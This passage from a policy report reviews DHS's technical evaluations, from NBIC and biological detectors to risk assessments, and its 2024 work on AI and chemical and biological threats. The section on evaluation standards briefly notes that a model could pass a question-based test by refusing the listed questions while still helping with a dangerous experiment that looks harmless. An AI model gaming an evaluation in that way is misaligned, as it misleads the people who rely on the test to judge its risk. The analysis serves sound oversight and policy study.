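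NBIC did get around these barriers at the VA, though slowly. The department lent NBIC a liaison in 2011, agreed to share data in 2015, and from June 2017 let authorized NBIC analysts use de-identified, aggregated data from its medical records. NBIC also helped the Interior Department improve a database of wildlife deaths, and its analysts could then extract the data more easily. Both deals worked because NBIC sought specific data that the owners could lawfully share and offered them something useful.

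In 2009, DHS defended itself by saying that it could not compel cooperation. GAO answered that this was why NBIC needed to be good at collaboration. Both points are fair. NBIC's managers could have answered their partners' questions and shown them the draft plan without any new law. But better collaboration would not have changed the CDC's agreements with the states, and legal power might not have been enough either. HHS has a statutory duty to build a national network for data on human health, yet GAO found in 2022 that it had made minimal progress. Any DHS office that wanted to test a company's AI model would also depend on cooperation that it could not easily compel, although it would be negotiating with a few developers rather than dozens of agencies and states.

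### Five options

GAO found many obstacles in 2015 but made no recommendation. It set out five options, without estimating their cost, and said that some could be combined.

Congress could have strengthened NBIC's analytic role by giving it new authority to obtain data and money for statistical tools. Staff would have spent less time on daily summaries and more on forecasts and on searching for links between data sets. This might have required changes to privacy rules and would probably have cost more than NBIC's whole budget. Nobody knew how often combined data would reveal a dangerous outbreak sooner than one agency's own data, and an earlier signal might not have led to an earlier response.

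NBIC could instead have become the government's coordinator for biosurveillance, responsible for carrying out the national strategy and bringing agencies together in a crisis. This would have made one body accountable for the whole system. But National Security Council staff already did part of this work, and a small center inside DHS would have struggled to direct larger departments, some of which doubted that DHS had much standing in health.

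A third possibility was to make NBIC a developer of new tools for everyone. It had already tested whether social media could reveal health trends and whether absences among DHS employees could reveal an epidemic. This option would have needed more money and research expertise, and it would have moved NBIC toward the role that the 2007 law defines least clearly. Choosing projects could also be difficult. NBIC had recently asked its partners to rank 13 proposals, then funded their third choice because the first two were not ready to start. Officials at one agency told GAO that they didn't understand why NBIC had chosen it.

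Staying with the 2012 strategic plan would have taken the least effort. NBIC was improving, agencies with only a limited role in tracking disease generally liked its reports, and trust takes time to build. But the plan did not solve the data problem. Eight of 19 agencies said that NBIC was achieving its mission to little or no extent, and more time might not have changed their minds.

Finally, Congress could have repealed NBIC's statute, saving $10 million to $13 million a year, and perhaps given the job to another agency. But 13 of the 19 agencies called the idea of a federal integrator very or moderately important. Repeal would also have lost whatever NBIC had learned, and any successor would have faced the same laws and reluctant partners.

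The support of those 13 agencies deserves some skepticism. An agency can call an idea important without committing anything to it, and only three agencies had a liaison at NBIC, with NBIC paying part of the cost of each. Seven of the 19 volunteered doubts that the mission was feasible. One pointed out that no reliable study had confirmed the concept and that no large biological threat had ever been detected by combining data in this way. An NBIC official said that most surveillance tools compare current figures with a normal pattern, but analysts tend to examine a pattern only after something draws their attention to it, and a new disease has no known pattern to look for.

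This doubt applies most to the first option, which would have spent the most money on early detection. It would have been better to start with a small trial in which NBIC hid the outcomes of past outbreaks from its analysts and checked whether combined data revealed the outbreaks sooner than each agency's data alone. In the end NBIC kept its existing role and looked for data that its partners could share, a modest version of the first option without the legal powers.

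### What NBIC did during the pandemic

In early January 2020, NBIC added the new coronavirus to its daily Monitoring List, an email that summarizes outbreaks around the world. Within weeks it was also producing a weekly report on COVID-19. It later produced 71 longer reports, which averaged about 40 pages and covered case counts, variants, vaccines and travel restrictions. A one-page slide of global and domestic figures went to more than 100 officials, including staff at the Pentagon and the National Security Council. By its own count, the center produced over 2,000 reports and other products on the disease.

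Most of this was compilation. The October 2022 edition of the long report cited more than 180 sources, among them the CDC, the World Health Organization and newspapers. NBIC officials said the center was valuable because it put such information into a form that people without medical training could use, particularly while the CDC was still organizing its response. Officials at the VA and the U.S. Geological Survey also found the summaries helpful when little was known, and a Department of Agriculture official said they remained the main source he or she shared with the department's leaders. In all, four of the 12 agencies told GAO that NBIC's information had supported their awareness or decisions during the pandemic. None of this was early detection, and GAO did not credit NBIC with noticing the virus before other agencies did.

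NBIC also did some analysis of its own. With HHS, it adapted a model of American hospitals to Mexico and Canada to estimate how many patients would need beds and ventilators. Border and military officials wanted to know whether people might cross into the United States for treatment. With the CDC, it used passenger data from Customs and Border Protection, another part of DHS, to trace how flights might spread the disease and to help with decisions about travel restrictions and airport screening. The flight analysis was closer to what Congress asked for because it combined health information with DHS's own data. GAO described the work but did not compare the projections with what later happened or establish whether they changed any decision.

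The center was short of staff to manage relations with other agencies. When DHS created the CWMD Office in December 2017, it reassigned both federal employees on NBIC's outreach team. The advisory board of senior officials from partner agencies stopped meeting and did not meet again until October 2021, more than a year and a half into the pandemic. An exercise with the VA in August 2020 showed that the two organizations still had not finished writing their data-sharing rules, three years after NBIC's analysts gained access to the data.

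NBIC's list of recipients grew from roughly 1,300 to 1,950 in the first year of the pandemic. By 2023 the Monitoring List went to about 1,500 federal addresses, 650 state and local ones, 100 in Congress and the courts, 40 abroad and 10 in private companies. NBIC said most of its federal readers work outside public health, in areas such as emergency management and law enforcement. A plain summary of what the CDC already knows can be new and useful to them, which largely explains why readers like NBIC more than the disease specialists do.

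### What satisfied readers can prove

DHS made a similar argument in its reply to the 2015 audit, noting that GAO had not surveyed state and local users, who might value NBIC's reports more than federal agencies did. At the time, 338 people in state, local, tribal and territorial bodies, including health departments and police, received the daily email. GAO replied that it could not say how much those readers valued the reports, and that by law NBIC is expected to reach state and local governments through its federal partners where possible. DHS's objection was sound, because an audit that interviews the best-informed readers will understate the value of a summary written for less-informed ones.

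In the 2023 audit, representatives of two national associations of health officials said they routinely read NBIC's reports and found them helpful for following events abroad. But the associations' staff work at the national level, so their opinions can't show whether a county health officer or a police department ever acted on a report.

NBIC's own survey, conducted in March 2023, had more favorable results, but NBIC received only 148 replies to the 1,522 surveys it sent, and 53 percent of the replies came from within DHS. Among those who answered, 94 percent agreed that its products were accurate, 88 percent that they were timely, 84 percent that their organizations used them and 72 percent that they contained information not seen elsewhere. If all 148 answered the question about use, about 124 people said yes. The true share among everyone surveyed could then be anywhere from 8 percent,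 if none of those who didn't reply would have said yes, to 98 percent, if all of them would have. People who never open NBIC's emails are probably less likely to fill in its survey, so the true figure is likely to be well below 84 percent.

Email records show that recipients opened an average of 16 to 21 percent of NBIC's messages each year between 2019 and 2022. Open rates are an imperfect measure of readership, because one address may serve a whole office and most recipients can see a preview without opening the message. A low rate is also normal for a daily email that people scan for the occasional item of interest. Still, these rates suggest that NBIC's regular audience is smaller than its mailing list.

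The survey question closest to early warning asked whether an NBIC product had "ever" been the first place the reader heard about an emerging event, and 52 percent said yes. A single occasion in several years would be enough for that answer. A yes also doesn't show that NBIC knew before other agencies, since the CDC might have published the same news the day before without the reader seeing it.

NBIC could measure its speed directly. According to GAO, the center's analysts compile a daily internal review that records what they knew, when they knew it and from what source. For every serious outbreak over five years, an evaluator could compare the date of NBIC's first report with the dates on which the CDC, the Department of Agriculture and the World Health Organization reported it. The same records could show how often NBIC raised false alarms and how many serious outbreaks it picked up late.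 None of the three audits made this comparison. The comparison would not show whether a two-day lead had saved any lives, but it would be much better evidence than satisfaction scores.

The 2023 audit found that NBIC had no adequate way to judge its own plans. Its five-year strategy, issued in 2019, had no numerical targets. One measure was the percentage improvement that other parts of DHS reported in how well NBIC met their needs, but the 2023 survey had no question that could be used to calculate it. NBIC was also supposed to issue a detailed plan each year, but it didn't issue the first until March 2023, when about six months of the five years remained. That plan listed 25 milestones without dates, one of which was simply to "strengthen relationships" with the rest of DHS.

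NBIC blamed a staff shortage, and its strategy team had no federal employees from 2017 until late 2020. That explains the delay but not the vague milestones, because NBIC's December 2022 plan for working with state and local governments had both targets and dates. The 2009 audit had already asked for performance measures. In 2015 GAO was satisfied with NBIC's response, which included a new survey of federal readers every two years, but NBIC dropped the survey after 2016–2017, once DHS had moved the few people it depended on.

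GAO recommended that future plans include clear measures and deadlines. DHS agreed and said it was writing a strategy for 2024 to 2028 that would include them. As with Gen-2, the department had run the program for well over a decade before committing to define success.

### NBIC in late 2026

When the CWMD Office closed, NBIC moved to the Office of the Secretary. Its 2026 budget is about $24 million, roughly 50 percent more than the $16 million or so it had in 2022 and 2023, though the figures may not cover exactly the same costs. Congress has therefore not taken up the option of closing it. The latest available staff count, from April 2023, was six federal employees and about 30 contractors, so NBIC already relied mostly on contractors before the CWMD Office closed.

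The move could help NBIC if being closer to the Secretary gives it more influence when it asks other departments for data, but it doesn't remove the legal limits on what those departments may share. It could also disrupt NBIC, which lost its outreach staff, its reader survey and, for several years, the board through which its partners were supposed to guide it in the previous reorganization.

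## Other biological detectors and other DHS technical assessments

BioWatch may have struggled because detecting germs in city air is very hard, or because DHS managed the program badly. The Postal Service and the Defense Department have fielded biological detectors too, and their results suggest how well another organization could have done. DHS has also made technical judgments unrelated to air sampling, such as which pathogens terrorists might use. If those judgments have the same faults as BioWatch, the faults probably come from the department.

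### The Postal Service's anthrax detector

Postal Service engineers chose the core technology for an anthrax detector in February 2002, a few months after the anthrax letters, and issued requirements for a pilot system that April, according to *How the Biohazard Detection System was developed*, by the letter carriers' union (NALC). By the end of 2005 the Postal Service had installed 1,373 units, including spares, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Biohazard Detection System Consumables* (2006). Each unit sits at the front of a machine that sorts letters and cancels their stamps, and the machine can't run unless the detector is on. The detector collects air from the machine and tests it every hour, only for anthrax.

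If the Postal Service's anthrax detection system finds spores, it emails designated officials, who set off the fire alarms to alert workers, according to Government Executive's *Postal Service completes test of new anthrax detection system* (2003). The Postal Service also has a procedure for isolating and tracking the mail after an alert. Because it owns the building, employs the workers and controls the mail, it doesn't need a conference call among city, state and federal officials to decide what to do.

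In August 2009 the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman (2009), announced that its postal detectors had run eight million tests without a false positive. At BioWatch's rate of 160 alarms in about two million samples, they would have produced about 640 alarms. The count deserves some caution because it comes from the company that sells the system. Even if it is accurate, zero false positives in eight million tests rules out only false-positive rates above about 1 in 2.7 million, with 95 percent confidence, so it could not prove that a machine met Gen-3's limit of 1 in 10 million.

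Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of organism. None of the BioWatch alarms that GAO counted came from a test for anthrax. If BioWatch had tested only for anthrax, its official record would also show no such alarms, although the alert at the 2008 Super Bowl shows that an anthrax test can still cause a scare. The Postal Service also knew where to sample, because a contaminated letter passes right by the sampler, while a cloud can miss a city's collectors.

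Northrop Grumman also built NG-ADS, the Gen-3 prototype that fell short in DHS's tests. The company could make an automatic detector that worked in a mail machine but not one that met DHS's needs in subways and on streets, which is good evidence that DHS's task was much harder. The Postal Service didn't follow a model process either, since it chose its technology two months before it issued the pilot requirements.

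The Postal Service approved $532 million to develop, buy and install the postal system and expected to spend another $526 million on consumables over five years. That comes to about $210 million a year, more than twice what BioWatch costs. The system's actual cost was probably lower, because the cartridge supplier's agreement for 2007 to 2011 was worth at most $200 million, according to Security Today's *Cepheid, Northrop Grumman Enter Into Agreement for Purchase of Anthrax Test Cartridges* (2007). Even with $200 million for consumables, though, the system would have cost about $146 million a year.

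The system also had problems. In April 2004 the Postal Service delayed the rollout because several of its 15 pilot sites had produced inconclusive tests (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). The inspector general found that the detectors ran about two unnecessary tests per machine per day, mostly because they kept running while the mail machines were idle, and estimated that this waste cost nearly $80 million. Some post offices sent stamped mail through equipment without detectors until headquarters told them to stop in December 2005. The detectors could not have recognized the ricin, a plant toxin, that people mailed in the spring of 2013.

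### Military detectors

Some critics think DHS should have borrowed from the military. At a 2016 hearing, subcommittee chair Martha McSally complained that BioWatch relied on aging equipment although other agencies had fielded more advanced detectors (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Detection and Surveillance Programs*, 2016). Mauroni's *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (2026) notes that DHS's early leaders turned to the Energy Department's laboratories, whose projects were often immature, rather than to the Defense Department.

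The military's own test results make its detectors look less attractive. In February 1996 the Pentagon approved a written requirement for the Joint Biological Point Detection System, which was supposed to identify up to ten agents in under 15 minutes from a vehicle, a ship or a fixed site. In early 2002, before the main field tests, the Army asked for urgent delivery. In that autumn's tests the machine detected and identified agents better than before but gave more false positives, and it ran for an average of 54 hours between serious failures when the requirement was 144. These figures come from *Joint Biological Point Detection System (JBPDS)*, a report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses equipment independently of the officials who buy it.

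In the next round of tests, in November 2003, every version had a high rate of false positives. DOT&E also concluded that nobody could validly estimate how likely the machine was to detect a real attack, because the relationship between the harmless stand-ins and the real agents was too uncertain. GAO reached a similar conclusion about BioWatch 12 years later. The Pentagon, which has more experience with biological defense than DHS, also could not solve this problem quickly.

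In 2009 DOT&E judged the system effective for helping Army and Navy commanders decide when to start medical treatment after certain attacks. It judged the system ineffective for the Air Force's planned use, and the Air Force withdrew. The Pentagon approved full production that October, even though DOT&E had found the Army's version unreliable.

The armed services required a portable successor, the Joint Biological Tactical Detection System, to give no more than one false alarm a week across a whole network of detectors. That limit would allow one network 52 a year, while BioWatch's worst year had 31 across the country. DOT&E reported in 2013 that a single prototype gave a false alarm every 30 to 97 hours, so a network of ten would have produced about 17 a week even at the best rate. A decade later, DOT&E's *Joint Biological Tactical Detection System (JBTDS)* found satisfactory progress but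 also poor reliability and a high rate of false alarms in one environment. The final operational test slipped to the end of 2025, and DOT&E planned to report the results in a classified document.

Military laboratories are also more tolerant of error. The Department of Defense found that a system its laboratories use to confirm biological agents made a false identification in 1 percent of realistic samples, and still rated it effective. That rate may be acceptable in a laboratory that tests only suspicious samples, but across BioWatch's 235,000 filters a year it would mean about 2,350 false results.

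The military has not built a detector that DHS could simply have installed in cities, but it did write down its requirements six years before the first urgent deliveries. DOT&E, an independent office, could then compare the results with those requirements and publish the shortfall, which was 54 hours against a required 144. GAO could not make a comparison like that for Gen-2 because DHS had never written down a required figure. Detectors perform badly outdoors because the task is difficult, but that difficulty doesn't explain why DHS had no standard to measure them against.

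Mauroni adds that Northrop Grumman once offered DHS an improved but more expensive version of BioWatch, and that the department lacked the ability to test such offers properly. He also blames Congress, which he says deliberately kept DHS from improving its capabilities. He gives no details of either claim, but his complaint about testing is more specific than the usual criticism of BioWatch's age, and it concerns the skill that a government needs when a company brings it a new product.

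### The 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

DHS's first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment is the closest precedent in this record for judging an AI model, because both tasks require somebody to decide who might attack, how, and with what result. A risk assessment is mostly reasoning, so its quality depends more directly on the people who make it than that of a detector, which can fail because its chemistry doesn't work.

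A 2004 presidential directive told DHS to assess biological threats every two years. DHS finished the first assessment in January 2006. It covered 28 biological agents and sorted them into groups by risk, so that officials could decide where to spend money on defense. DHS then asked the National Research Council to review the method. The Council published its final review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, in September 2008.

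DHS had used an event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into steps such as choosing a target and choosing, producing and releasing an agent. Experts estimate the probability of each branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that attack. Separate models estimate how many people it would harm. Engineers use the same method to estimate the risk of accidents, in which valves and pumps fail at rates that don't depend on anyone's intentions.

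The National Research Council committee's main objection was that terrorists choose. They can see a country's defenses and adjust their plans, so the probability that they pick a given agent should come out of the analysis instead of going into it. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that there will be one attack, that experts put the chance of agent A at 70 percent and agent B at 30 percent, and that A would kill 10,000 people and B 8,000. The expected number of deaths is:

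0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 8,000 = 9,400

The government then buys a treatment that cuts deaths from A to 1,000. With fixed probabilities, expected deaths fall to 3,100, and the treatment seems to save 6,300 lives. But if the terrorists learn about the treatment and switch to B, 8,000 people die, and the treatment saves only 1,400 lives. An assessment with fixed probabilities can make a defense look much better than it is, and DHS had designed this one to guide spending on defenses.

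The committee found other faults:

- DHS published only relative scores, without the number needed to convert them back into probabilities and casualties. Two agents with scores of 1 and 0.5 might be expected to kill 10 and 5 people or 10,000 and 5,000. The committee said this made the results impossible to understand or reproduce.
- The model of how disease spreads needed data that did not exist for any agent on the list.
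- The calculation of the expected number of repeated attacks was mathematically wrong. The committee added that after a first attack all the other assumptions would change anyway.
- Experts had to give a range of possible probabilities for each step, with a weight for each, when only the average affected the result. Somebody who thought 10, 20 and 30 percent equally likely could just as well have written 20.
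- DHS used technical terms inconsistently, and the software was so slow and awkward that its creators had to tend it.

It credited DHS with setting out the structure of an attack and identifying the agents to assess. But it unanimously advised DHS not to use the assessment for decisions until it had corrected the faults.

DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the review. It admitted one mathematical error, which it had already corrected and said had not affected the results, and it attributed the other alleged errors to the committee's misunderstanding. It called the four recommendations behind the committee's conclusion "substantially flawed." In reply to the main objection, it said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they estimated the probabilities, and that one committee member had agreed this was possible. It argued that the committee's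 alternatives assumed a terrorist who always knows which choice will do the most damage, which even the US government can't always predict. It also said that the committee's chair had been presenting one of those alternatives at conferences, and that its own simpler analysis had agreed with 75 to 80 percent of the rankings.

DHS's answer is partly convincing. Real terrorists make poor choices, and a model in which they always find the deadliest option would also be misleading. DHS also polled outside specialists, who considered its use of expert probabilities reasonable or at least debatable. In the invented example, terrorists who never heard of the treatment would behave as the fixed probabilities predict, so the true benefit would lie somewhere between 1,400 and 6,300 lives. But DHS's answer holds only until officials use the assessment to choose a defense. After that, the estimates are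 out of date unless the analysts redo them with the new defense in mind. The 75 to 80 percent agreement is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because two methods can agree if they share assumptions.

DHS responded to the criticism much as it had with BioWatch. It agreed to most of the recommendations, had already put several into the 2008 version, and disputed the conclusion. It publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left DHS to decide which ones qualified. It deserves credit for requesting the review and giving the committee the full assessment.

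DHS's assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had a limited effect on decisions. DHS spent at least $70 million on more than 20 of these assessments from 2004 to early 2012, but they directly informed only 2 of 12 response plans, according to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012). The planners who used the assessments found them more accurate than DHS's earlier assumptions.

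### The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal

DHS also tried to replace the radiation monitors that scan trucks and containers at ports and border crossings. The existing monitors detect radiation but can't identify what is emitting it, so harmless cargo such as cat litter and ceramics also triggers them. The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal was supposed to identify the source and spare officers many unnecessary inspections.

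GAO told Congress in 2007 that DHS had biased the early tests. DHS's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office had run practice trials with almost all of the materials it planned to use in the formal tests, then let the manufacturers adjust their machines to recognize them. A good score therefore showed that the machines could identify those materials in those arrangements, but not how they would perform on a smuggler's shipment.

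DHS ran more rigorous tests in 2008. GAO acknowledged in 2009 that the testing had improved but reported that the new portals were clearly better than the old ones only when the radioactive material had light shielding. The advantage shrank with somewhat less or more shielding. In 2011, DHS abandoned the plan for full deployment.

GAO's 2015 report listed the portals, the border fence and Gen-3 as purchases that ran into trouble in testing because DHS rushed to deploy them. The portals are particularly relevant to the CWMD Office, which later wrote about AI, because DHS merged the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office into it when the CWMD Office was created in 2017. By then, the nuclear office's portal tests had publicly shown that results are useless when the manufacturer knows the test in advance.

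### Evaluations that DHS did better

DHS's scientists have also reported unwelcome results plainly. In 2018 they commissioned a report on the trigger devices that BD21 would depend on. According to the Los Angeles Times, the report described "clear limitations" and warned that the devices often could not distinguish deadly pathogens from pollen or paper dust. Four of the devices failed to detect fine, unclumped anthrax spores, the kind that a skilled attacker would probably make. The devices detected small particles of simulated virus in 8 of 168 attempts. DHS's evaluation was better than its later decision to go ahead with BD21.

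The Science and Technology Directorate's Biometric Technology Rallies, which began in 2018, are a more complete success. Companies bring face and iris recognition systems to a test site in Maryland, and hundreds of volunteers walk through them as travelers would at a checkpoint. In 2020 the directorate tested 60 combinations of cameras and matching software on 582 volunteers, with and without face masks. DHS reported that the median combination identified about 93 percent of people without masks and 77 percent of people with masks. The best identified about 96 percent of people with masks.

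The rallies have several advantages over the BioWatch tests. The testers know who every volunteer is, so they can check every result. They use real faces, whereas BioWatch's testers had to use stand-ins. Every company's product is tested on the same crowd under the same conditions. The directorate runs the rallies to compare products, not to justify a purchase it has already announced, so a poor score embarrasses the company rather than the department.

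DHS could have copied the last two of these for Gen-3 or the radiation portals. The others depend on what is being tested. Testing whether software recognizes a face produces hundreds of clear right and wrong answers in a day, and is much easier than estimating how a city would fare in an attack that has never happened.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Task | Who set the requirement | Who ran the test | Outcome |
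|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal detector | Find anthrax inside mail machines | Postal Service | Postal Service, with outside reviewers | In use nationwide by 2005; no false positives in 8 million tests, by the maker's count |
| Joint Biological Point Detection System | Identify up to ten agents near troops | Armed services | Military test agencies, assessed by DOT&E | Full production in 2009; the Air Force withdrew |
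| BioWatch Gen-3 | Detect five agents in city air automatically | DHS | Independent laboratories and a field-test group | Cancelled in 2014 |
| 2006 risk assessment | Rank 28 agents by risk | White House directive | No test; National Research Council reviewed the method | DHS revised it but disputed the review |
| Advanced Spectroscopic Portal | Identify radioactive material in cargo | DHS | DHS | Early tests biased; dropped in 2011 |
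| BD21 triggers | Detect suspicious particles in air | DHS | Testers working for DHS's science staff | Serious faults reported; DHS later paused BD21 |
| Biometric rallies | Recognize travelers' faces or irises | Science and Technology Directorate | Same directorate | Regular comparisons of products |

DHS did reasonably well when the testers had no stake in the product, as with Gen-3, the BD21 triggers and the rallies. It did worst with the portals, where the office that wanted them also ran the tests. The military and postal cases suggest that false alarms and weak sensitivity outdoors would have troubled any agency. The missing Gen-2 requirement and the late justification for Gen-3 look more like DHS's own doing, although the Postal Service and the Army also hurried after 2001.

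These patterns rest on seven cases that were not chosen at random. Auditors usually look where Congress already suspects trouble, so failures make up a larger share of the public record than of the department's work as a whole. If DHS carried out 100 evaluations and got ten wrong, and auditors examined eight of those ten and two of the others, the audits would show a failure rate of 80 percent when the true rate was 10 percent. Nobody has published a list of all DHS's technical evaluations from which to calculate the real rate.

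The comparison also can't fully separate the department's performance from the difficulty of the task, because no other agency has tried to monitor the air of 30 cities for several pathogens every day. The Postal Service had an easier job, and the military's users tolerate false alarms. Most of the DHS cases date from before 2012, when the department was young. The rallies and the trigger report are more recent and more favorable, but two good evaluations are too few to show that the department has improved.

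## What DHS has done to assess AI risks

DHS's work on AI is the most direct evidence of how well it could judge a frontier model, but that work is limited and includes no publicly known test of one. In April 2024 the CWMD Office finished its report on whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. That year GAO also published two audits of other DHS work on AI, one on the department's list of its own AI systems and one on its assessments of the risks AI poses to services such as water and electricity. The main federal tester of frontier models is in the Commerce Department, and DHS is one of more than ten agencies that send experts to it.

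### The CWMD Office's report

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave DHS 180 days to report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The order told DHS to consult experts about how AI might make these threats worse, according to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. DHS also had to assess which models might pose such risks and make recommendations about their use, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The CWMD Office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024. DHS at first published only a fact sheet and released the full text on June 21.

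Mary Ellen Callahan, a lawyer who led the office from 2023 to 2025, said on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that her staff talked to every major developer of large language models, as well as allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics, and repeatedly circulated their findings among other federal agencies. DHS Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas wrote in the report that the contributors also included the Energy Department and outside organizations that evaluate models. The staff concentrated on chemical and biological weapons because much of the relevant science is on the public internet and models have already learned it. They left nuclear and radiological weapons to the Energy Department, which was writing a separate classified report.

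Callahan described only consultation. She did not mention her staff testing any models, although she said some developers had asked the office to look at their work.

Her summary of the findings was fairly reassuring. She said AI had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, but it would lower the barriers for everyone, including people who meant harm, so the government should set standards now rather than in five years. In FedScoop's *DHS official*, an interview from May 2024, she said that "they say" ChatGPT was like having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and that later models might be more like a graduate student. Such a student could help search for a new compound on a computer but could not yet help make it. She thought that might change in three to five years. She told Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the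 AI threat*, that studying the subject had made her "more sanguine," partly because physically making a weapon was still hard.

The claim that AI had not made weapons easier to create is a claim about uplift, and Callahan cited no trial to support it. "They say" suggests that the comparison with a student came from the people her staff consulted. Some of them work for companies with a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, though the office also heard from academics and outside evaluators without such an interest. The report also weakened one of her reasons for calm. According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the report noted that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could let somebody develop parts of a weapon without attracting attention.

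The office doesn't deserve much blame for not testing anything. The order had asked for consultation, six months is a short time to recruit volunteers and run an uplift trial, and the office's usual work was training and equipping police, border officers and local agencies. But its conclusion depended on expert opinion in the spring of 2024, so it applies only to the models those experts knew. The order asked for a single report, so nobody had to repeat the assessment when better models came out.

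### What the report recommended

Many of the recommendations don't depend on being able to tell whether a particular model is dangerous. The office wanted companies that sell high-risk tools, such as software for designing biological molecules, to check who their customers are. It also suggested "safe harbor" rules that would protect scientists from prosecution if they report a dangerous discovery, including an accidental one. It proposed keeping some sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to how a pathogen causes disease, out of public databases that developers might use to train models. That could hinder vaccine researchers, who use the same sequences, and Callahan acknowledged that it would be very hard to protect information already on the internet.

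The most important recommendation for model evaluation was that the government write standards for large language models. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reported that these would consist of questions, or lines of questioning, with "thresholds for unacceptably dangerous responses," but that it was not immediately clear what this would involve.

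The office correctly recognized that an evaluation needs a threshold, which DHS had not done for Gen-2 in its first 12 years. But it recommended setting one without proposing a value. A standard made of questions would also measure something narrower than uplift. A model could fail the test by repeating alarming textbook passages that don't add to the danger. It could also pass by refusing every listed question and still help with a dangerous experiment that looks harmless.

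Secrecy makes such a standard harder to write. If the government publishes the questions, developers can train their models to refuse exactly those, and attackers may learn from them which steps matter, but most developers can't use questions that are kept secret. Callahan wanted government experts to turn what they knew into unclassified guidance that was useful without being "a specific recipe." The report also proposed training in CBRN threats for evaluators who passed a background check or held a security clearance. This is probably more workable, because cleared evaluators can see the actual concern instead of a less detailed version.

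### Guidance instead of government testing

Callahan said the office had recommended against having the government "red team" private models, which means attacking them to find out what harm they can do. It preferred to give developers guidelines and benchmarks for doing this themselves. The report also called for a standard framework under which third parties would test models before release.

Callahan drew her reasoning from online advertising, which she had worked on in the early 2000s. Advertising companies had promised to regulate themselves, but nobody had told them precisely what to do. Each applied the promises in its own way, which led to what she called a race to the bottom. In 2023 the main AI developers made similarly broad safety promises to the White House. Callahan found that some had since hired chemists and biologists while others relied on their usual security staff. She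 believed they all wanted to do a good job but did not quite know how, so the government should give them a common standard.

Without a common standard, companies with good intentions might produce results that nobody can compare. A standard does less about a company that decides compliance is too expensive. Callahan's host pointed out that nobody was really judging whether the companies kept their promises. She answered that breaking a voluntary commitment might have legal consequences, and she told Nover that there could be civil penalties. She did not want to start with new regulation, which she and Mayorkas considered reactive and likely to address outdated problems. She preferred to use existing laws, such as those on exports, intellectual property and foreign investment, and to ask Congress for more only if gaps appeared.

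When developers apply a standard to themselves, the government also has to rely on what they report. Independent laboratories, not the manufacturer, showed DHS how far the Gen-3 prototype fell short.

### What became of the advice

None of the recommendations was binding. Callahan expected the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, to do most of the work of spreading them. The institute had just hired specialists in chemical and biological threats, and its staff had taken part in the discussions behind the report. Her office was also writing a plan to carry out the recommendations.

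President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. In June the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The CWMD Office has also closed, so no single organization is now clearly responsible for carrying out the report's advice.

The government now tests companies' models itself through CAISI, contrary to the report's position on the central question. This testing resembles the report's framework for testing before release, but that is weak evidence that the report influenced it, because other people were proposing such tests at the time and the institute existed before the report.

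The CWMD Office wrote the report while facing closure unless Congress extended its legal authority. Callahan said afterwards that the report demonstrated the office's value. The threat of closure gave her staff a reason to do the work well, but also to present theirs as the right office to handle the subject.

### GAO's two audits

The 2024 report dealt with models that others build. The best source on how well DHS understands the AI it uses is GAO's February 2024 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*.

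A 2020 executive order requires federal agencies to publish an inventory of how they use AI. For its 2022 inventory, DHS's technology office received 79 entries from the rest of the department and cut them to 21, for example by removing research projects and anything sensitive. Two of the 21 were cybersecurity tools run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, and GAO chose both for review. After a series of interviews and document requests, CISA staff told GAO in July 2023 that one of the tools, which scores how far to trust reports of cyber threats, was not AI. The technology office had relied on each part of DHS to know whether its own entries were AI and had not checked them.

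Officials in the technology office said they had included the tool because it met the executive order's very broad definition of AI. DHS also described it as a predictive model, which many people would call AI, so this may have been a dispute about a definition and not a blunder. But two parts of the department disagreed about what the tool was, and the disagreement came to light only because auditors asked. The CISA staff who worked on the tool said they did not understand how to get an entry removed, and it was still on the public list that November. One doubtful entry out of two is too little evidence to estimate how many of the other 19 were wrong, but it does show that DHS lacked a basic check.

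The other tool looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats so that an analyst can remove it. GAO then compared CISA's management of this tool with 11 good practices for managing AI. CISA fully followed four and partly followed five. It did not follow the other two, which were to document where the data used to develop the tool came from and to assess whether the data were reliable. Those are among the first things an evaluator would ask about somebody else's model. DHS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, but in early 2026 GAO still listed them as open, meaning it had not confirmed that DHS had carried them out.

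GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a separate report published in December under the same main title, deals more directly with AI's dangers. Biden's order had also required federal agencies to assess how AI might endanger critical infrastructure, such as power, water, banking and hospitals. Nine agencies wrote 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for elections. DHS was one of the nine and supplied the guidance and template the others used. GAO checked whether each assessment did six things.

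| What an assessment should do | Did it fully, out of 17 | Covered by DHS's 2023 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Document its method | 15 | Yes |
| List the uses of AI in the sector | 17 | Yes |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood | 0 | Only without likelihood |
| Measure the level of each risk | 0 | No |
| List ways to reduce the risks | 16 | Yes |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 | No |

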